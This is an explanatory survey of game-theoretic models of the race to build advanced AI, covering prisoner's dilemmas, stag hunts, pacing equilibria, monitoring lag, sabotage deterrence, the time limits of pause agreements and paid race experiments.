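In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers can choose how safely to build AI but not whether to build it, and one of them always wins. In the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher adds the option of pausing.

If both developers pause, each gets 0. If one races alone, it builds superintelligence and with probability *p* loses control of it, in which case both developers lose *X*. Otherwise it gains *W* and its rival loses *W*. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses of *W* cancel out on average. The table shows one developer's expected payoffs.

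| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pX* |
| Race | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pX* | −*pX* |

Against a rival that races, racing is always better, by (1 − *p*)*W*. Against a rival that pauses, racing is better only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pX*, which means that

*p* < *W*/(*W* + *X*)

Below this threshold, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each does best by matching the other's choice, so the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad (*X* = 9*W*), and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

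With *W* = 1 and *X* = 9, a disaster risk on either side of the threshold gives these payoffs.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause while the rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The essay concludes that above the threshold a treaty would not strictly need enforcement, because neither side would want to break it if each were sure the other would comply. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is better only when *q* exceeds (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pX*). With *X* = 9*W*, the required probability is 44 percent when the disaster risk *p* is 20 percent, 63 percent when it is 15 percent and 100 percent when it is exactly 10 percent. A game just above the threshold is technically a stag hunt, but it is nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma because each developer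 must be almost certain that the other will pause.

The essay also points out that the harm from losing does not affect the threshold, since a developer whose rival pauses cannot lose. But it does affect how confident a developer must be that its rival will also pause. If the harm were 3*W* instead of *W*, a developer facing a 20 percent disaster risk would need to be 62 percent confident instead of 44 percent.

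A model from RAND, an American research organisation, gives a similar result for a milder kind of restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each chooses between a careful pace and a faster one. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that stays careful while its rival speeds up has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is below one half.

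Speeding up against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and a stag hunt if the loss is larger. For example, if first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the loss is 10 and a stag hunt if it is 30. If *x* were 0.45, speeding up would hardly help. The gain would be only 4, and a loss of 10 would also make the game a stag hunt. So despite its title, the RAND report does not establish that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

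### Unequal beliefs, smaller prizes and shared disasters

These thresholds assume that both developers estimate the same risk of disaster. Suppose that A puts the risk at 5 percent and B puts it at 20 percent, with *X* = 9*W* for both. Racing is dominant for A. B would pause if A did, but B can see that A will race, so B races too. The careful equilibrium therefore disappears if even one developer thinks the risk is low enough to make racing dominant.

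Views of the stakes also differ. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero". One reader objected that superintelligence could let the people in charge live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks this way may value winning so highly that even a large risk of disaster falls below the threshold.

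A smaller prize lowers the threshold. If *X* stays at 9 and *W* falls from 1 to 0.5, the threshold drops from 10 to about 5 percent. Evidence that the first superintelligence would not bring lasting dominance is therefore also evidence that a joint pause could be stable.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster would not restrain everyone, even if the disaster were severe and struck everyone. In the threshold game, when a developer's rival races, the term −*pX* appears in the developer's payoff whether it races or stops, so the term drops out of the comparison. Making the disaster ten times worse therefore gives the developer no additional reason to stop.

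Tan finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model, in which two developers choose when to deploy AGI and the winner takes everything. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", they deploy even though the expected value, counting the possible disaster, is negative. A worse disaster widens this region, because it lowers the value of deployment without making either developer wait longer. Tan's remedies are to share the prize and to make whoever causes a disaster pay for it. No court could enforce that liability after human extinction, but Tan argues that it could still deter developers. They cannot tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, so liability for survivable failures discourages them from risking either kind.

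Tan's conclusion is partly compatible with RAND's stag hunt, because in both models racing is the best response to a rival who races. In RAND's model, countries choose before a race begins, while in Tan's, developers are already racing and take the rival's speed as given.

The cancellation also requires that a second racer add no danger. Suppose, again with *W* = 1 and *X* = 9, that the disaster risk is 15 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two. Against a racing rival, a developer's expected loss is 2.2 if it pauses and 2.7 if it races. Pausing is then best whatever the rival does, so the game is harmony. A second racer could add danger if the loser's AI could also escape control, or if competition made both developers more careless. Abraham and colleagues list this added danger among the possibilities their model leaves out.

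### Firms that race for something they would rather nobody built

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) models a similar problem among many firms, each of which divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Up to a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it. Beyond that number, firms still race even though the expected value is negative.

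Suppose the winner gets 1 and the losers get nothing, unless there is a disaster, in which case every firm loses 9. With few firms and a disaster risk of 5 percent, achieving AGI is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 to the winner. With many firms and a risk of 20 percent, it is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so a firm would rather nobody achieved it. But dropping out does not stop a rival from achieving it. If a rival does so at the same risk, the firm can expect −1.8, which is worse than the −1 it would expect from winning. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

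Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but beyond the critical number of firms it raises the risk of disaster. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce that risk if there are many firms, but increase it if there are few. Nobody knows which case applies to today's AI industry, because that depends on unmeasured quantities such as how much safety a given amount of money buys.

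In this model, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita offers this kind of reasoning as one explanation for why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

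### When one state is ahead

A leader and a laggard can have different reasons to race. Roussel and colleagues allow for this in a model of two states that each either race or pause. Pausing means taking every precaution, so a state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win. A safe win is worth 1, and uncontrolled superintelligence is a loss of *C* for both states.

| Outcome | What is stable | When it occurs |
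|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* is low, especially if the states are level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | *C* is moderate and the states are close |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* is high |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | *C* is moderate and one state is well ahead |

Suppose the states are level, a safe loss is worth nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then give Preemption if *C* is below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. If a safe loss is worth 0.3, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is then less confident that cutting corners will win it the race.

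Subversion requires a larger lead. Racing gives a state a speed advantage of 0.15, so a leader ahead by 0.2 can pause and still win about 62 percent of the time. If *C* is 2, the leader prefers to pause. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause but a 38 percent chance if it races alone, so it races. An agreement between equals would not solve this problem, because the laggard needs a reason to accept second place, such as a share in the benefits.

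All these figures are based on a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a racing state that wins and no risk for a state that pauses. Roussel and colleagues draw the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. But the surveys concerned advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model should be the additional risk from racing. If that were 5 percent, *C* would have to exceed 2.9 instead of 1.6 before two evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause.

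Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onward. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that it outweighs rivalry for the people making the decisions. Rendall and colleagues note that as recently as August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

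### Whether racing is in a state's own interest

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and doubts that fear of AI would lead to a treaty. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argues that governments that took the danger seriously would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Each would be tempted to break an agreement and would expect the other to be tempted too.

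Hunter Ash, writing on social media in 2026, argued that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AI. A state can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused and retaliate if attacked. With superintelligence, Ash says, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so a state that has paused has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence would work only if the risk of disaster were well above 50 percent. In the threshold game, this is true only if the loss from a disaster is no larger than the gain from winning. His point about retaliation is stronger because it explains why a state might demand a lot of trust before pausing.

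Racing can make sense even for a state that has no interest in domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which American leaders consider as bad as losing control. Building it would therefore halve the chance of the worst outcome.

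Some advocates of racing add that delay improves safety less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to align them, and that those systems could do some of the alignment research. Slowing AI development might therefore slow safety work too, and it would postpone cures and economic growth.

Katzke and Futerman reply that if the assumptions behind racing are true, racing is also extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let one state disarm all others, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival might hold off if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It might hold off if it did not know how far the project had come, but a project this large is unlikely to stay secret. It might also hold off if it thought it could win,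 but then it must be so close behind that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman make the same kind of argument about control. Superintelligence could give one state complete military dominance only if it improved too quickly for anyone else to catch up, and they argue that AI would be hardest to control under those conditions. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States. They conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

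Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of the case for racing but dispute the payoffs it assumes. They argue that a state might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and that rivals could prevent this by stealing the leading model or sabotaging data centres. Alignment would not prevent a war or stop a government from misusing its AI. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

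Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the prisoner's dilemma from the first section to reflect these points. The payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the added risks, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because dominance is doubtful. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint now both give 3, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. Racing is no longer better in every case, but it is never worse, so these payoffs alone give no reason for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not put much weight on the exact values, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Their case depends on their further claim that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

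In Katzke and Futerman's example, the 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence favours racing only if American restraint would not lower it. If a joint agreement brought the chance below 10 percent, holding back would be safer for the United States, even by a purely selfish standard. A model in which both sides choose once, at the same time, cannot represent this influence, so Fudenberg and Koh and others study rivals who can react over time.

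In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries. More recently, Rendall and colleagues judged that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, which also suggests that its choice is still open. But an agreement would have to be verifiable, and opponents of racing disagree about how easy that would be. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and its abilities hard to measure. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually make them unnecessary for advancing AI.

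## When rivals can keep to a safe pace over time

Developers can change speed at any time, and each can see some of what its rivals are doing. So a developer may slow down because it expects its rival to notice and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two developers that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

### When racing and pacing are stable

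In the model, each developer picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. The capability frontier is the leading developer's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Only while the frontier is above the threshold can a disaster occur, and it could then happen at any moment and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur if none has happened yet, and it may rise as the frontier gets further above the threshold. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

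A developer's progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Each developer's profit therefore grows at rate α − β if both race, but at only *g*(α − β) if both pace. Developers discount the future at rate *r*.

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and the two developers start level with each other and with safety. Per unit of initial profit, the two courses are worth

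pacing together: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing together: 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing together is worth more than racing if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth in profit that each developer gets when both race. If a developer's rival will race regardless, the rival's speed doesn't depend on the developer's choice, and the developer's own extra speed raises the growth of its profit by (1 − *g*)α. The danger therefore has to be greater before slowing down alone is worthwhile.

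These two quantities are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. The theorem also covers hazards that rise with distance from the threshold. For these it uses the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing |
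| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which developers base their speed on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on past actions. In the pacing equilibrium, developers that are level at the threshold pace together. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

In the lowest range of hazards, the developers are in a deadlock, since both prefer racing together to pacing together, whatever the public would prefer. The middle range resembles a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because each developer sees the other's speed immediately and can respond, so there is no range in which both would rather pace together but cannot sustain it.

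### The cost of slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. From a tie on the threshold, pacing together is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 to each developer, and racing together is worth 1/2.9 = 0.3448.

Suppose that one developer is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival is slightly behind at 0.1. If the leader moves at half speed while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat until then, because its own progress adds 2 × 0.5 to the growth rate and the rival's progress subtracts 1 × 1. This safe interval is worth (1 − *e*^(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504 to the leader, and the value of whatever follows is discounted by a factor of *e*^(−0.6) = 0.5488.

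| What happens | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| The leader races at once | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows down, the rival catches up, and both race | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 |
| The leader slows down, the rival catches up, and both pace | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699 |

If the rival will race no matter what, a leader that slows down gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up slightly worse off. If the rival will keep to a safe pace once it has caught up, slowing down is the leader's best choice. The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain, so the leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will keep to a safe pace. A leader with more to give up would need that chance to be higher.

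Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8, and racing would stop being an equilibrium. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can, because racing then moves the frontier into danger only slowly.

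Whether developers keep to a safe pace also depends on how capable their models already are. A model that is too capable for existing safety methods remains dangerous during a pause, and a developer far above the threshold would have to wait a long time for those methods to catch up. Past a certain distance, it prefers to keep racing, even in the pacing equilibrium. Nobody knows where today's AI falls on this scale. But Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so developers that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to pace.

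### How monitoring lag brings the dilemma back

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so rivals may be late to discover that a developer has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this lag by assuming that new capability stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, until the developer deploys it. The capability brings in profit and creates risk only once it is deployed. Suppose both developers pace as long as everything they see is consistent with pacing, and race forever if it is not.

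A developer that cheats can then race for *L* units of time before its rival reacts. This gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps for good because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if there is no lag, 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. Honest pacing is worth 0.4 whatever the lag, so it can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61.

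| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

Long lags matter most when the danger is moderate. In that case, both developers would gain from pacing together, but each would gain even more by cheating, so they face the prisoner's dilemma again. The lags in the table are not forecasts. With *r* = 3, one unit of time would be 30 years for a developer that discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The practical suggestion is for developers to let outsiders report on their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, as the kind of body that could place evaluators inside a company.

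In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a starker choice, in which a developer that stops can never restart. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. A developer left racing alone at that point would rather stop, so each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes.

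Faster news can also do harm if the developers distrust each other. Suppose each thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational and will otherwise race no matter what. They could still both stop at an agreed moment, but each is tempted to race on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting for proof when news is faster. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, an agreed stop is an equilibrium if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, but not if it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units. Below 0.56, restraint becomes possible again, this time because a developer can stop first and wait for a rational rival to respond without losing too much.

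Armstrong and colleagues found that developers who know more about each other's capabilities usually take more risks, which seems to contradict the pacing model's conclusion about monitoring. The results differ mainly because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose a safety level once, so nothing a leader does after learning that a rival is close can influence that rival. In the pacing model, developers learn about each other's conduct while they still have time to respond.

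The same evaluator's report could encourage restraint or haste, depending on when it arrives. If two developers learn that they are level a year before either can deploy a dangerous system, each knows the other would soon notice if it sped up. If they learn this just before deployment, they may skip their final tests. Tan expects a similar change as a race nears its end. Verification calms a leader whose rival is far from being able to deploy, but a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

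### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan's own model is about that last stage, where the shared disaster cancels out just as it does in the threshold game when a rival is sure to race. Suppose that deploying AGI costs *I*, that the system is safe with probability π, and that a safe system brings *V* to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other developer. An unsafe system costs each developer *D*. The payoffs are

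deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. For example, let *V* be 2, *I* be 1 and π be 0.8. If *D* is 10, deploying first is worth −1.4 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −2. If *D* is 100, the payoffs are −19.4 and −20. Deploying first is better by 0.6 in both cases, although both developers would be better off if neither deployed.

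This result depends on the assumption that if one developer holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. If holding back instead has any chance of leading the rival to hold back too, in which case both get 0, then a worse disaster makes holding back more attractive. A 30 percent chance is enough to make it the better choice when *D* is 10, and a 3 percent chance is enough when *D* is 100.

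Fudenberg and Koh's model behaves like Tan's when two developers are level and one of them is certain to race. If the other slows down, the frontier still moves just as fast, so the risk is no lower. The main difference between the two models is therefore whether a rival will respond. Tan's assumption that a rival won't is plausible for a final deployment that would give the winner lasting control, because there would be no later chance to respond. It poorly describes the years before that, when developers release one AI model after another and keep watching each other.

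A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first lowers the expected loss by 0.1 × *D*, so a worse disaster gives it a stronger reason to go first. In the example, this raises the advantage of deploying first from 0.6 to 1.6 if *D* is 10, and to 10.6 if *D* is 100. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

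### Deploying too early and waiting for someone else to try

Many AI failures would be survivable, and developers could learn from them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two developers that can each deploy a system now or test it privately and decide later. Deployment shows everyone whether the system is safe, while private tests may miss a problem. If a deployed system is unsafe, it does damage once and its developer withdraws it. A developer that deploys a safe system early keeps more than half of the market when a rival joins later.

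Suppose private tests would find every problem. A system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, a safe one earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its developer 5 in liability. Deploying now has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 in the first period. Since testing would reveal as much as deployment would, the two developers would earn the most in total if both waited. But deploying early also brings a larger share of the later market. The table assumes that the two systems have the same flaws, so either both are safe or neither is.

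| Early developer's later market share | Later gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 | Both deploy now |
| 70% | 0.16 | Both deploy now or both wait |
| 60% | 0.08 | Both wait |

In the middle row, the gain of 0.16 is smaller than the loss of 0.2, so neither developer wants to deploy first alone. If both deploy, they split the market and the expected loss, which falls to 0.1 each. Deploying early then makes sense for each developer because the other is doing it. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

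Similar technology makes such races more likely. If the flaws in the two systems were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 80 to 64 percent. Each developer would then be less likely to face a safe competitor later, and the gain in the top row would drop to 0.19. Deploying now would no longer be the best response to every choice the rival could make. Many AI systems are built with the same few methods, which is one reason to expect their flaws to be correlated.

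When private tests are less reliable, the developers may have the opposite problem, because each can learn from the other's experience. Suppose the systems share their flaws and have a 25 percent chance of being unsafe, tests find 70 percent of unsafe systems, and an early developer keeps 60 percent of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas give one developer these payoffs over both periods.

| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
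|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.056 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means waiting. Waiting is dominant, so both rivals wait and get 0.056 each, although each would get 0.125 if they deployed together.

The delay is a loss for the developers, but it may be good for everyone else. Liability may cover only part of the harm, and Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither developer to deploy early. Their result also requires that an unsafe system can be withdrawn. A developer can gain by letting its rival discover that a medical chatbot gives bad advice, but not by letting it discover that a superintelligence cannot be controlled. The incentive to wait therefore offers little protection against the disasters in the other models.

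### Threatening to race again

Most of the arguments for mutual restraint assume that a developer that speeds up will regret it. The simplest punishment is for its rival to speed up too. Fudenberg and Koh show that, provided the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, developers who see each other's speed can pace permanently if and only if each does at least as well when both pace as when both race. They can sustain this by agreeing to race forever after any violation. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. If the effective hazard is above that cutoff, developers can keep pacing without the threat.

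Threatening a permanent race is a crude way to enforce a safe pace, because one false alarm could start the race. Developers can also cooperate successfully without being safe. If profits grow quickly enough relative to the hazard, two developers can agree to take turns racing ahead of the threshold. Both then earn more than they would by pacing, but they create a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

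### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also damage its rival's project instead of speeding up its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as a counterpart to nuclear mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI. They might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre.

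Sabotage has one clear advantage over a threat to race, because it slows the violator without adding a second racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as promising because it gives both sides reason to slow down.

Keeping rivals to a safe pace by threatening to interfere with their AI projects is demanding. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states would have to agree on clear red lines and be able to see when a rival crossed one, and each would need the means and the will to act. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. Governments might also be too slow to develop the necessary methods.

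AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. This is the same problem as monitoring lag, but a state that misreads its rival's progress under MAIM might attack without cause, rather than start an unnecessary race as it might under a pacing agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence could become more dangerous over time, because missiles may be the only credible threat left if projects become well protected against hackers and spies.

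Critics also question whether such threats promote stability. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, reports that Rehman and colleagues called them "unilateral and coercive". It replies that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. Even if that settles who is to blame, a state under attack could still retaliate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that states rely instead on mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience. Restraint and reassurance would still require some way to check what the other side was doing.

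### Why agreements may run out of time

Even reliable monitoring may be enough for only a limited period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both pause AI development but keep acquiring computing power, which doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after a year of honest pausing, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a violation and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

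In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other finds out in time and resumes development, both are back to 1. If the chance of timely discovery is *c*, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2(1 − *c*) + 1*c* ≤ 2.5

This requires *c* to be at least 32 percent. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. The example reaches this limit when the follower needs less than 6.9 months to catch up, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

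| Version of the example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up 4.4 months after the start. In that case, the two could not begin an agreement at the main example's monitoring costs, but they could at half those costs.

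The threat to resume racing can also fail when racing is so dangerous that the leader would not carry out the threat. When Gan uses the risks from the AI development scenario on which the model is based, a race that starts immediately has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a three-year joint pause. Early in the pause, the two sides are therefore in a game of chicken. A leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

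The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that overtaking the leader's frozen level is enough for a decisive victory. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake a leader that waited out the full three-year pause, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

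Stored-up computing power makes a secret restart faster in every version of the model that Gan tries, so this mechanism is more robust than the dates. It is a challenge for Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is longer than any period in the table and would probably need much cheaper inspections, or a limit on new chips as well as on research.

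## How people and AI models behave in simulated races and crises

The models in the last two sections assume that developers work out their payoffs and act on them. Researchers can partly test this assumption by paying people to play a race, or by putting language models in charge of imaginary companies and states. In these experiments, people respond only weakly to the size of the risk, and language models differ so much from each other that few conclusions apply to all of them.

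### The model behind the race experiment

The best-documented race experiment builds on an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, 100 virtual developers race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some always develop safely, some always unsafely, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, but each has a chance *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

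Suppose the prize is so large that nothing else matters. Two safe developers share it, so each earns at a rate of 1/2. Two unsafe developers also share it but reach it *s* times as fast, so each earns (1 − *p*)*s*/2. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns (1 − *p*)*s*, while its rival gets nothing. A safe pair therefore does better than an unsafe pair if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

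Safe behaviour spreads through copying only under a stricter condition. A developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival has to earn more by being safe, so 1/2 + 0 must exceed (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2. This gives

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, the population drifts toward unsafe development even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without any rules, and below 33 percent the developers are better off being fast. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range, though with more than two developers in a race this range grows until it includes everything above 78 percent. If the prize is far in the future, developers can instead be more careful than their own earnings justify. But these results are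 based only on the developers' earnings, so they are not an argument against regulating AI that could harm other people.

### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han turned this race into a paid online game. Each participant ran a company and competed against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

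Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group whose moves were unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

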